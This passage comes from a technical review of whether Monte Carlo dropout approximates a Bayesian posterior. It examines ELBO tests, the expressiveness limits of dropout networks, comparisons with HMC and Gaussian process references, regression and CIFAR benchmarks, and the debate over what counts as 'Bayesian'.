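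A later method, *Rate-In* (2024), adapts the dropout rates at prediction time to meet a limit on the information lost to dropout. On synthetic data, its intervals were narrower and more stable than those from a constant drop rate of 0.10, and it reached the same rates from different starting values. However, the user must now choose the limit instead of p.

### Testing the bound against held-out data

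Learning p from the ELBO makes sense only if a higher ELBO means a better model. To test this, Gal and Mark van der Wilk trained the four-layer ReLU networks described earlier with drop rates from 0 to 0.75, three times at each rate, and compared the ELBO with the log-likelihood of test data.

With the precision set to τ = 50, the ELBO and the test log-likelihood rose and fell together, and τ = 20 gave very similar results. At τ = 10, however, dropping half the units gave a higher ELBO but a worse test log-likelihood than using no dropout. The average size of the test errors did not follow the ELBO even at τ = 50, so the agreement there came mainly from the predicted spread.

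*Uncertainty Quality*, which describes the original set-up, gives the true precision of these data as 10, so the disagreement appeared when the model had the right noise level. At τ = 50, the model assumes a noise variance of 0.02 when the real value is 0.1, and variance from the masks can make up the difference. If the predicted mean is correct, a mask variance of 0.08 raises the expected log-likelihood from −1.46 to −0.27 per test point. At τ = 10, the assumed noise variance is already correct, and the same mask variance lowers the expected log-likelihood from −0.27 to −0.34. Gal observes that at τ = 50 the networks without dropout could not capture the full range of the noise and that raising the drop rate helped. The agreement at τ = 50 and 20 is therefore weak evidence that q had moved closer to the posterior, since the mask variance may only have compensated for the model's underestimate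 of the observation noise.

Gal offers four hypotheses for the disagreement:

1. The prior terms dominate because there are too few data for so large a model.
2. The model is misspecified, for example because its prior is inappropriate.
3. The terms of the ELBO that depend on p are wrong. The KL condition fixes only the gradient in the trained weights, so it allows any function of p to be added.
4. p is a parameter of the model and not of q, so changing it changes the evidence that the ELBO bounds.

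In support of the first, Gal repeated the τ = 10 experiment with 50 million points and found that the ELBO and test log-likelihood then agreed. The thesis gives the size of the original dataset as 5,000 points in the description of the experiment but 50,000 in this comparison. The plotted values fit 5,000, because with 50,000 points the large constant in the KL term would be about 2,200 nats per point, a tenth of what the plots show.

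The plotted values also support the third hypothesis. Dropout uses one mask entry per unit, so the mask entropy for 4,096 hidden units is at most 2,839 nats, or 0.57 per training point. Yet the ELBO varied by about 400 nats per point between dropout rates. Counting the entropy once for each of the network's 3.1 million weights would give a range of about 435 nats per point. The calculation probably did this, which would be correct for dropconnect but not for dropout. If so, the reward for dropping half the units was several hundred times too large. Even the correct 0.57 would have been enough to change the ranking at τ = 10, where the test log-likelihoods differed by only about 0.4, so the first hypothesis may also be right.

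*Concrete Dropout* reports a similar mixed result on MNIST, where the ELBO was a good guide to the prior length-scale l but not to other settings. Its success with l is surprising, because using the objective to choose l failed badly in the one-weight example. The paper's KL formula leaves out the term in log l that caused that failure, which may explain the difference.

### Whether p belongs to q or to the model

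Gal's fourth hypothesis matters because raising the ELBO is sure to bring q closer to the posterior only while the model stays fixed.

If the weights are random and have a Gaussian prior, p appears only in q, so the evidence does not depend on p and training may choose it freely. Hron and colleagues' quasi-KL divergence also removes the ambiguity in the third hypothesis, because its limit contains exactly −H(p) for each mask entry and no other function of p alone. The objective of *Concrete Dropout* is then well defined for this model, apart from the smoothing of the masks, but like the repaired objective, it is not a bound on the evidence.

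If the masks are random and q equals their prior, p is part of the model, and there is no KL term to favour randomness. When the weights and p are trained together, switching dropout off can then always do at least as well, because the average log-likelihood over masks cannot exceed the log-likelihood under the best single mask. An unmasked network can reproduce the effect of that mask by setting the dropped weights to zero. Anyone who takes this view therefore has to choose p by validation.

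Maeda's version separates the two roles. The mask prior has a fixed keep probability f, which belongs to the model, and q has its own keep probability p, which training adjusts. For each mask entry, the KL divergence is

−H(p) − p log f − (1−p) log(1−f)

At f = 0.5 this equals log 2 − H(p), which is the entropy term in *Concrete Dropout* plus a constant. Learning p by that method therefore rewards randomness in the same way as a prior belief that each unit has an even chance of being in use. A different prior would change the learned rates. With f = 0.9, p would settle at 0.9 instead of 0.5 if nothing else influenced it, and it would stay near 0.9 in a wide network with little data.

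## Dropout uncertainty compared with exact or near-exact posteriors

Even with a sound objective, training can only return a distribution from the family that dropout generates, and the best member of that family may be far from the posterior. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore require that the family contain a good approximation and that the method select it. The problem lies in q if the family has no good approximation, and in the objective if there is one but training moves away from it. The user's choice of p, l, τ or training time can also produce poor results.

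Assessing dropout's uncertainty estimates requires a reference posterior. Small linear models have an exact formula for it. For neural networks, researchers often use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws weights by simulating a particle moving over the posterior density. Its samples converge to the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Another reference is the Gaussian process that a Bayesian neural network approaches as its hidden layers become infinitely wide. Most comparisons look at predictions instead of weights, because very different weights can produce the same function.

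### The regression benchmarks of 2016

The best-known early evidence for MC dropout came from tests of prediction on held-out data, without a reference posterior. Gal and Ghahramani used ten regression datasets, ranging in size from 308 measurements of yacht hulls to 515,345 songs. They copied the design that Hernández-Lobato and Adams had used a year earlier to test probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), which fits an independent normal distribution to each weight. The baselines were PBP and Graves's 2011 variational method. The networks were small, with 50 hidden units, and the keep probability was 0.95 or 0.995. Gal and Ghahramani tuned τ separately for each dataset, using validation data.

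Dropout had the highest test log-likelihood on all ten datasets. Its margin over PBP ranged from 0.015 to 0.12 nats per test point, and its margin over Graves's method was often larger, reaching 1.88 nats on the yacht data. PBP had a lower prediction error than dropout only on the yacht data.

These margins are weaker evidence about uncertainty than they look, because a more accurate mean also raises the log-likelihood. A method that assigned every prediction the same normal error, with a standard deviation equal to its root-mean-square error (RMSE), would have an average log-likelihood of −1.42 − log(RMSE). The last column of the table gives this value.

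| Dataset and method | RMSE | Reported log-likelihood | With constant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, dropout | 2.97 | −2.46 | −2.51 |
| Boston housing, PBP | 3.01 | −2.57 | −2.52 |
| Concrete strength, dropout | 5.23 | −3.04 | −3.07 |
| Concrete strength, PBP | 5.67 | −3.16 | −3.15 |
| Energy efficiency, dropout | 1.66 | −1.99 | −1.93 |
| Energy efficiency, PBP | 1.80 | −2.04 | −2.01 |
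| Yacht, dropout | 1.11 | −1.55 | −1.52 |
| Yacht, PBP | 1.02 | −1.63 | −1.44 |

Dropout's reported scores are within about 0.06 nats of what a constant error would give, and on two of the four datasets they are slightly worse. A well-chosen τ and an accurate mean therefore explain most of its performance. Gal and Ghahramani ran the Boston test without dropout and got a log-likelihood of −2.59. That network had no uncertainty about its weights, yet it nearly matched PBP and beat Graves's method by 0.31 nats. Adding dropout raised the log-likelihood by another 0.13 nats.

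Two updates in October 2016 revised the dropout results. The reported standard errors had been 4.5 times too large, a factor of roughly the square root of 20, the number of random splits averaged over. The original experiments had also limited training to match PBP's running time. With ten times as many passes through the data, the log-likelihood on the energy data rose from −1.99 to −1.72, and a second hidden layer raised it to −1.48. Both gains are much larger than the original margin of 0.05 over PBP, so using the original scores as a baseline means comparing a new method with an undertrained network.

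In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) point out that good held-out scores on such benchmarks do not imply an accurate approximation to the Bayesian average over weights. Foong and colleagues suggest that a bad prior and bad inference might together give useful uncertainty estimates that have little to do with the exact posterior. This could apply to the 2016 settings. With l = 0.01, 13 standardised inputs and 50 hidden units, the network's output has a prior standard deviation of about 180,000, while the targets have a standard deviation of 1. The benchmarks are evidence that tuned dropout predicts well, but they do not test q or the objective against a posterior.

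### What one hidden layer can express

Foong and colleagues proved a limit on q itself for fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer and masks on the hidden units but not on the inputs. The variance that the masks give to the prediction is a convex function of the input, so along a straight line between two inputs it can never exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. If the variance is low at two clusters of data, it must also be low everywhere between them, however wide the gap.

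The proof is short. Let h_i(x) be the output of hidden unit i and m_i its trained output weight. The masks are independent, so the variances of the units' contributions add up:

variance of the prediction at x = p(1−p) × Σ m_i² h_i(x)²

Along any line, a ReLU unit's output is zero on one side of a point and increases linearly on the other, so its square is convex. A sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is also convex.

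For example, suppose the data lie at x = −1 and x = 1, and the network has two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), each with an output weight of 2. At p = 0.9 the variance is 0.36x², which is 0.36 at both data points and zero halfway between them, where there are no data. Adding a unit with constant output raises the variance by the same amount everywhere. So if the variance is equal at the two data points, it can at most stay constant between them. When Foong and colleagues trained a 50-unit dropout network directly to reproduce a variance curve with a hump in the middle, they got an almost constant function.

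The result does not depend on the data, the prior, the weight decay or the optimiser, and changing p changes only the multiplier. The proof uses only the independence of output weights from different units, so it also covers Gaussian masks. The result may not hold for correlated weights, because negative covariances can produce a hump in the variance. The limit is weaker if the network also masks its inputs. The variance at the origin then cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround it. A similar limit applies to independent normal distributions over the weights along certain line segments, where the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends.

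Exact predictive variance is also convex in Bayesian linear regression, so convexity is not a fault in every model. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what exact inference does in the network, using 50 hidden units and data in two clusters in a plane. HMC and the infinite-width Gaussian process gave almost indistinguishable results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Dropout was as confident between the clusters as at the data. No setting of the trained weights could have produced the right shape, so the failure is due to the choice of q.

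### Deeper networks and the choice of objective

The limit disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that, for any drop rate strictly between 0 and 1, a wide enough dropout network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function on a bounded region. In their construction, one unit in the second layer represents the mean and another represents the standard deviation. The construction is longer for dropout than for normal distributions because no masked weight can be made nearly deterministic. The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input but not the correlations between predictions at different inputs.

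It also fails at any depth if the network masks its inputs. When a network has a single input, dropping it gives the same distribution of outputs at every x, which limits how small the variance can be. If the average predictions at two points differ by Δ, the variance at one of them is at least αΔ²/4, where α = (1−p)/p. For p = 0.9 and Δ = 2, the standard deviation is at least 0.33 at one of the points, even with unlimited data. This limit comes from q, and the user can avoid it by leaving the inputs unmasked.

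Even when the variational family contains a good approximation, training may not find it. Foong and colleagues tested networks of increasing depth at 300 points along the line through the two clusters. At each point they divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by the approximation's, so a ratio of 1 means agreement. Dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, and adding layers did not help. Results were similar on five-dimensional data with a dropout rate of 0.05, where networks with one hidden layer often gave a smaller standard deviation between the clusters than at them.

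Foong and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the effect of the objective from that of the optimiser. They set the variational parameters so that the predictions closely matched a reference with the right hump, and then continued to maximise the ELBO. Training removed the hump, so they conclude that the objective is at least partly at fault. This problem is separate from the undefined KL divergence, because minimising a well-defined KL divergence in weight space can still produce predictions with the wrong shape.

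### Gaps and extrapolation in the 2025 study

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, ran a similar comparison on functions they generated themselves. The one-dimensional function was

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²

with r₀, r₁ and r₂ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, with no training data between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained on 15, 50 and 150 points with noise of standard deviation 0.05, and also on 50 points with noise of 0.2.

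The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, a drop rate of 0.15 on the hidden layers and an L2 coefficient of 0.0001. One reference was a Gaussian process whose covariance falls off smoothly with distance. The other was a Bayesian network with two tanh layers and normal priors on its weights. Its posterior was sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning version of HMC.

Both references gave narrow 95% intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's interval had about the same width everywhere. More data improved its mean prediction, including in the gap, but the interval's width still varied little across regions. The interval widened by a similar amount in all regions with the larger noise. Four runs from different random starting weights produced different means but the same flat variance.

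In two dimensions, Djupskås and colleagues excluded from the training data a circle containing oscillations that appeared nowhere else. The Gaussian process, trained on 500 points, had low uncertainty outside the circle and high uncertainty inside it. A dropout network with two hidden layers of 124 units each needed 10,000 points to fit the training region as well as the Gaussian process did. The network's variance was constant across the field, even though its errors inside the circle were large.

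Pooling the predictions of dropout networks with different starting weights produced intervals that widened in the gap and outside the data. Their shape was even closer to the Bayesian references when the networks were trained without dropout, so the extra width came from disagreement between networks, not from the dropout masks.

All these experiments used one drop rate, so they do not show how a different rate would change the profile. With a single hidden layer, the convexity theorem rules out a hump in the gap at any rate. With two layers, another rate might change the shape as well as the width. Verdoja and Kyrki measured how the rate affects the overall size of the spread, not its shape across a gap.

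The cause of the failure is harder to identify here than in Foong and colleagues' tests. Two hidden layers with unmasked inputs can in principle produce the right variance, which suggests that the objective or the tuning is at fault, although 32 units may be too few. The L2 coefficient stayed at 0.0001 as the dataset grew, so at l = 1 the formula for τ implies a noise standard deviation of 0.06 for 15 points and 0.19 for 150, and the network was approximating a different posterior each time. The three methods also used different models, with ReLU units, tanh units and a smooth covariance function, so part of the difference may come from the priors. The sampled network is an imperfect reference too, because its interval near the data hardly changed when the noise quadrupled. Foong and colleagues used matched priors and found the same failure, so these weaknesses probably do not explain all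 of it.

The flat profile is compatible with the carbon dioxide experiment of 2015, where the spread of a ReLU network's predictions grew with distance from the data. A ReLU unit's output grows without limit in one direction, so the variance from its dropout mask eventually grows too, but over a short distance it may barely change. The growth comes from large activations, which a gap between two clusters does not produce.

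### Point masses and an exact posterior

Le Folgoc and colleagues used a regression with a closed-form posterior. Their model adds up ten fixed bump-shaped curves, each multiplied by an unknown weight with a standard normal prior, and the noise has a known standard deviation of 0.25. When each weight has its own mask entry, the dropout distribution q puts all its probability on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of weights. The true set is not among them, so its probability under q is zero.

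They measured the KL divergence from the exact posterior to each approximation:

| Approximation | KL(posterior‖q) in nats |
|---|---|
| MAP | infinite |
| Dropout | infinite |
| Independent normals | 3.19 |
| Normal, 1 shared direction of covariance | 1.70 |
| Normal, 4 shared directions | 4.25 |
| Normal, 10 shared directions | 0.84 |

The divergence is infinite for any approximation made of point masses, including a MAP estimate. A set of 1,024 exact draws from the posterior, treated as point masses, would also have an infinite divergence and give the true weights probability zero. Yet averaging over those draws would give excellent predictions, so an infinite divergence is not evidence that a set of points is a bad one.

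The divergence is also the reverse of KL(q‖posterior), which variational inference minimises. KL(q‖posterior) is large when q puts mass where the posterior has little, while KL(posterior‖q) is large when q misses places where the posterior has mass, so an approximation can improve on the first and get worse on the second. This may be why four shared directions scored worse than one, even though the more flexible family includes the simpler one, but imperfect optimisation could also be the reason. For dropout, KL(q‖posterior) is no more informative, since it is also undefined for point masses.

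Le Folgoc and colleagues have a stronger argument about where the points lie. Ten trained numbers determine all 1,024 locations, because each point is the trained vector with some entries set to zero. With two weights trained to (3, 4), dropout's points are (3, 4), (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), and at p = 0.9 they have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The posterior may have a single peak around (3, 4) and almost no probability near the other three points. The masks create dropout's multiple peaks whatever the data. Unlike the infinite divergence, this is a real defect of q, and it also made dropout's variance so badly wrong in the one-weight example.

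### Long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs

For image classifiers, the main reference comes from Izmailov and colleagues, who ran HMC on a 20-layer residual network trained on about 41,000 CIFAR-10 images. They kept 720 samples from three separate chains. The run used 512 specialised processors and took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. The chains did not mix perfectly in weight space, but about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of agreement between chains.

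They did not test dropout, but they compared other methods that need less computation with this reference, using agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images on which the method and the reference choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so lower values mean a closer match.

Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, later tested ensembles of dropout networks against the same published HMC samples. They trained 50 networks separately with dropout and took one prediction from each, with one random mask. Their results are in the last two rows of the table.

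| Method on CIFAR-10 | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Single ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Independent normals | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Ensemble of 50 ordinary networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Best cheaper sampling method | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Balabanov and colleagues: 50 ordinary networks | 92.5% | 0.100 |
| Balabanov and colleagues: 50 dropout networks | 94.1% | 0.080 |

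In the most favourable comparison between dropout and a near-exact posterior, the dropout ensemble agreed with HMC about as often as one HMC chain agreed with the others. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble raised agreement from 71.4% to 77.2% and reduced total variation from 0.298 to 0.222.

The result does not carry over to MC dropout on a single network. Here q is a mixture of 50 separately trained dropout distributions, a much richer family. Balabanov and colleagues regard single-network methods as less effective because they explore only one region of the posterior. Drawing more masks from each network made little difference. They also chose drop rates to match the HMC results, which ordinary users could not do without an HMC run.

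On small two-dimensional classification tasks, the ranking reversed. Ensembles of 1,024 dropout or dropconnect networks, with two hidden layers of 10 units, were further from HMC than ordinary ensembles. The best method switched units at random between two trained sets of weights instead of between one set and zero. That change affects only q, which suggests that zero is a poor choice for the second point. The objective did reasonably well, since the training loss predicted which type of mask would come closer to HMC on both the toy tasks and CIFAR.

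A method can approximate the posterior more closely and still predict less well. On CIFAR-10, the HMC average had a calibration error of 0.059, meaning its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 6 percentage points on average. The error was 0.057 for the dropout ensemble and 0.028 for the ordinary ensemble, so the dropout ensemble was more faithful to the posterior but less well calibrated. On artificially corrupted images, accuracy was 71% for HMC, 76% for the dropout ensemble and 78% for the ordinary ensemble.

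Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, cite the HMC study as confirmation that approximations that take little compute often differ substantially from the posterior. More computation brings HMC closer to the posterior, but extra forward passes with dropout only describe the approximate distribution q more precisely. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) notes that neither MC dropout nor deep ensembles reach the true posterior in any infinite limit.

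### Tasks that need only a ranking

Many applications use uncertainty only to rank cases. In selective prediction, a model declines to answer its most uncertain cases. In out-of-distribution detection, it should be more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones. In active learning, it picks the examples whose labels would help most. Dividing every standard deviation by ten changes none of these rankings, so an approximation that is too narrow or too wide can still be useful.

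Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods, including MC dropout and dropconnect, on tasks such as selective prediction and detecting unfamiliar images. For selective prediction on ImageNet, a large image dataset, a single ordinary network was highly competitive. Its predicted probabilities ranked its errors well without any distribution over weights. A good result for dropout on this task would therefore be little evidence that q, its distribution over weights, resembles a posterior. Ensembles and several other methods clearly beat the single network on the harder test of detecting unfamiliar images.

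Tuning becomes more important when the probabilities themselves matter. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes MC dropout as less well calibrated than ensembles, largely because its performance depends heavily on the drop rate. Concrete Dropout addresses this dependence by learning the rate.

Dropout can also rank inputs incorrectly by uncertainty. Foong and colleagues tested active learning on the naval propulsion data, one of the ten datasets on which dropout had the best log-likelihood in 2016. They started each model with five labelled points and added 50 more, each time choosing the point with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the test error on data scaled so that always predicting the mean gives an error of about 1.

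| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen points | Gaussian process, random points | Dropout, chosen points | Dropout, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Using the Gaussian process's uncertainty to choose which points to label, instead of choosing at random, cut its error by a factor of three or more. Using dropout's uncertainty tripled the error with one hidden layer and lowered it by only about a tenth with three. Foong and colleagues found that dropout kept choosing points from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there did not fall, and missed other clusters entirely. The convexity theorem may contribute to the one-layer result, but it cannot explain the weak results of the deeper networks. A fixed drop rate would be expected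 to produce a spread that does not shrink as labels accumulate, so the fault lies in q and its tuning together.

Thompson sampling depends on the width of the uncertainty estimates as well as their ranking. Gal and Ghahramani tested it with one dropout mask per action in a simulation where an agent moves around a plane collecting rewards. The agent reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while a standard method that mixes in random moves took 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani attribute this to the masks still producing random moves when the standard method had switched to using what it had learned.

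## What the two sides mean by "Bayesian"

Gal and Ghahramani presented dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference in 2015, and six years later Le Folgoc and colleagues called MC dropout "essentially non-Bayesian". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because people use the word for at least four properties of a method:

- **Proper posterior:** the model has a prior that integrates to one and a well-defined posterior.
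- **Evidence bound:** training maximises a lower bound on that model's log evidence.
- **Closeness:** q resembles the posterior.
- **Useful averaging:** the method averages over plausible models, and this improves its predictions.

### A test for each property

A posterior is proper if the prior times the likelihood has a finite integral over all weights. A Gaussian prior with the usual likelihoods meets this condition, so a single network trained with weight decay has a proper posterior, as does an ensemble of such networks. Gaussian dropout with the log-uniform prior does not. The condition concerns only the model, so a method can meet it and still ignore everything about the posterior except its peak.

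In a model small enough to compute both the objective and the log evidence, one can check whether the first is a lower bound on the second. Variational inference with independent normals satisfies this bound by construction, but a point estimate does not. For one weight with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and one observation of 0 with noise variance 1, the MAP objective reaches 0.46, while the log evidence is −0.92. An ensemble has a separate MAP objective for each network and no joint objective. Dropout with L2 also fails to satisfy the bound if the weights are the random variables.

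To judge closeness, we can compare q with an exact posterior. In a linear model with one weight, a standard normal prior and one observation at x = 1 with noise variance 1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.71. The loss has a single minimum, so 50 networks trained from different starting points all end up with the same weight, and the ensemble has a standard deviation of 0.

An ensemble does much better when the posterior has several separate peaks. Suppose the model is f(x) = w² + wx, with a standard normal prior on w, and 100 observations at x = 0, each with noise variance 1, average 9. The data fix w² but not the sign of w, so the posterior has two narrow, equally high peaks near 3 and −3. At x = 1, the peak near 3 gives a prediction of about 12 and the peak near −3 gives about 6. The table assumes that the single networks end up at w = 3, that the ensemble splits evenly between the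 two peaks, and that dropout masks w with p = 0.9.

| Method | Predictions at x = 1 | Standard deviation | Log-likelihood if the next observation is 12 | If it is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 12 or 6, equally likely | 3.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Point estimate | 12 | 0 | −0.9 | −18.9 |
| Ensemble | 12 or 6, equally likely | 3.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| MC dropout | 12 (90%) or 0 (10%) | 3.6 | −1.0 | −18.9 |

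The last two columns test whether averaging is useful, which can be checked without knowing the posterior. Dropout's standard deviation is about right, so checking only the width of the predictions would not reveal that its average is no better than the point estimate when the observation is 6. The average is no better because the masks add a prediction of 0 instead of the missing 6.

Closeness does not guarantee useful averaging either, as the better calibration of ordinary ensembles on CIFAR-10 showed.

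### What each party claimed

Gal and Ghahramani claimed the first two properties. They wrote that a dropout network is "mathematically equivalent" to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, and that training "in effect" minimises the KL divergence to its posterior. Even if both statements held exactly, they would not show that the approximation is close to the posterior. They supported the usefulness of averaging with experiments and practical examples, such as a post office that passes a letter to a person when the network is uncertain. In their workshop paper, they made the weaker claim that most modern deep learning models "can be cast as" performing approximate variational inference, which requires only that a Bayesian interpretation exist.

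They also expected dropout's predictive distribution to have many peaks, which Le Folgoc and colleagues count as a defect. The two groups agree on what q looks like but disagree about whether that makes it a good posterior approximation.

Kingma and colleagues promised "a firm Bayesian justification for dropout training", based on a prior and a variational objective. For noise shared along a row, the version closest to ordinary dropout, their paper describes a more modest treatment in which only the mask entries have a posterior and training fits the weights and biases by maximum likelihood.

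Reviewers were already objecting to Kingma and colleagues' log-uniform prior before publication. One called it "quite forced" and pointed out that people often combine dropout with L2 regularisation, which the objective does not account for. Kingma and colleagues replied that the prior suits the floating-point format. They did not answer the point about L2 and omitted that sentence when they quoted the reviewer's comment, although a 5,000-character limit gave them little room. Another reviewer asked whether practitioners should use the improper prior or a Gaussian one, and found no clear message about what the connection was good for.

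The title of Hron and colleagues' 2017 workshop paper, *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, refers to Gaussian dropout with the log-uniform prior, which fails the test for a proper posterior. For Bernoulli masks, they made Gal's repairs rigorous but showed that the repaired objective does not bound the evidence. They also distinguish between interpreting dropout as Bayesian to explain why it works and doing so to suggest extensions. They consider the second aim arguably achieved and direct their criticism at the first.

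Much of this criticism came from people close to the original work, so the later papers are partly a self-correction. Ghahramani co-wrote both the 2015 claim and the 2018 paper, and Hron worked with Gal on *Concrete Dropout*. Hron and colleagues also thank Kingma and Molchanov for comments.

Le Folgoc and colleagues judge whether a method is Bayesian by how closely q matches the posterior. They wrote for researchers in medical imaging, where they describe MC dropout as a mainstream "free lunch" method. They classify it as variational inference, but call it non-Bayesian because q fits the original posterior badly and because they think the masks are better understood as a change to the model. The infinite KL divergence they report for dropout would count equally against an ensemble, however well the ensemble predicted.

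Osband is concerned with decisions. According to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, many popular uncertainty methods are poorly suited to problems where each choice affects what the system learns next. Osband and co-authors criticise dropout because, at a fixed drop rate, its spread does not shrink with more data. They also criticise bootstrap ensembles, which train each network on a resampled version of the data, because their only source of uncertainty is the data. In the linear model with no observations, weight decay would send every network's weight to zero, although the prior standard deviation is 1. To fix this, they add a fixed random network to each member of the ensemble, so that the members still disagree where there are no data.

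### Judging by the average instead of the label

Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that it makes no sense to sort these methods into Bayesian and non-Bayesian, because all inference in large networks is approximate. In their view, one can only ask how closely each method reproduces the Bayesian average over weights. They treat this average as an integral to be estimated from perhaps 10 to 100 networks. With so few, the best choices are weights that fit well and make different predictions, such as those of separately trained networks. These weights need not be random draws from the posterior.

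Their regression example used ten HMC chains of 500 samples each as the reference. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that reference than variational inference with independent normals, which was overconfident between clusters of data.

They also answer the usual reasons for calling ensembles non-Bayesian. One is that an ensemble does not converge to the posterior as it grows, but the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one peak, and most variational methods don't converge to it either. They accept that ensembles are often a poor approximation when the posterior has a single peak, and that exact averaging can predict worse than an ensemble when the test data come from a somewhat different distribution than the training data.

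Wilson and Izmailov find it curious that people call MC dropout Bayesian, since it does not collapse to a single model even when the posterior does, whereas an ensemble will. This is true when the drop rate p is fixed, but not when p is also learned during training.

Their standard suits someone choosing a method, because predictions can be compared with a reference. It does not settle the 2015 claim, which was about what the dropout loss optimises. Gillis and Trappenberg write that ensembles lack the formal variational or sampling justification of traditional Bayesian methods, but they also cite later work that makes the connection more rigorous. The evidence that predictions are close to the reference is better for ensembles than for single-network dropout, although dropout has the more explicit derivation.

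### Replies from Gal and co-authors

Gal does not appear to have published a direct reply to Osband, to Hron and colleagues or to Le Folgoc and colleagues. *Concrete Dropout* comes closest, by addressing the fixed drop rate. In it, Gal and colleagues say that well-calibrated uncertainty requires tuning that rate. This qualifies the 2015 promise of uncertainty estimates from existing networks, because a network with a drop rate chosen for accuracy may need retraining first.

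Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines*, defended MC dropout on experimental grounds. They found that researchers using the standard regression benchmarks had often trained their own models to convergence but compared them with baselines trained for only a fixed number of iterations. The complaint is reasonable, because dropout's score on the energy data improved greatly with longer training. But it concerns whether dropout's averaging over models is useful, rather than how closely dropout approximates the true posterior.

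Kingma does not seem to have answered the later criticism in print either. Molchanov, Vetrov and Kharitonov answered it by replacing the log-uniform prior with a fitted Gaussian one.

### How papers state the claim in 2026

Many readers now see the claim stated without its conditions. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes for a bachelor's course, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) writes that leaving dropout on at prediction time "has been show[n] to produce approximations of the Bayesian posterior distribution". The notes describe dropconnect in nearly the same words, and neither description includes the L2 penalty or the prior.

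A later experiment in the notes fits a noisy sine curve with training sets of different sizes. Valdenegro-Toro observes that the uncertainty from dropout and dropconnect seems to stay the same as the training set grows, though it falls with more data in a classification task. The fixed drop rate probably explains the regression result. A student who knows only the unqualified claim could wrongly conclude that the posterior itself does not narrow.

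Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, similarly write that dropout can numerically approximate a network's Bayesian predictive posterior. They chose a drop rate of 12.5% and a weight decay of 0.01 because this pair gave the highest accuracy. Under the variational reading, choosing these values also meant choosing a prior. With about 182,000 training spectra in the larger dataset and τ = 1 for classification, the formula for λ implies a prior standard deviation of only 0.016 for each weight. Nobody would be likely to choose that value to express a belief about the weights. However, they cite Loshchilov and Hutter for their weight decay, and if they used the decoupled form, the formula does not apply.

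Barton and colleagues' practical case for dropout does not depend on any of this. Dropout raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.6% on one dataset and from 92.8% to 93.9% on the other, and they measured its calibration directly. The missing conditions matter more when the spectra change. They balanced the classes in their test set, and they warn that their models may underestimate overall uncertainty when the classes occur in their natural proportions. A reader who treats the dropout spread as a posterior may trust it in that setting without testing its calibration again.

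Other papers qualify the claim, but not always where readers will see it. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache extend the argument to a method that drops whole blocks of layers. In the introduction, they list among their contributions a formal derivation that the method is "equivalent to a variational approximation" of a Bayesian network. They are more careful in the section on the objective, where they acknowledge that the KL divergence between a discrete q and a continuous prior is "ill-posed" and call the usual training procedure "a practical proxy" for optimising the ELBO. Someone who reads only the introduction will think the equivalence has been proved and will not know that it relies on this proxy.

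Gillis and Trappenberg add caveats about the quality of the approximation but not about the derivation. They write that MC dropout "corresponds to VI" with a particular q, then warn that q covers a narrow region around one peak, depends heavily on the drop rate and tends to understate uncertainty. They do not discuss the undefined KL divergence or cite Hron or Le Folgoc in their account of dropout. Their warning about narrowness is also incomplete, because Foong and colleagues found dropout too confident between clusters of data and somewhat too uncertain at the clusters themselves. Widening every interval by the same factor would correct the overconfidence between clusters but worsen the excess uncertainty at them.

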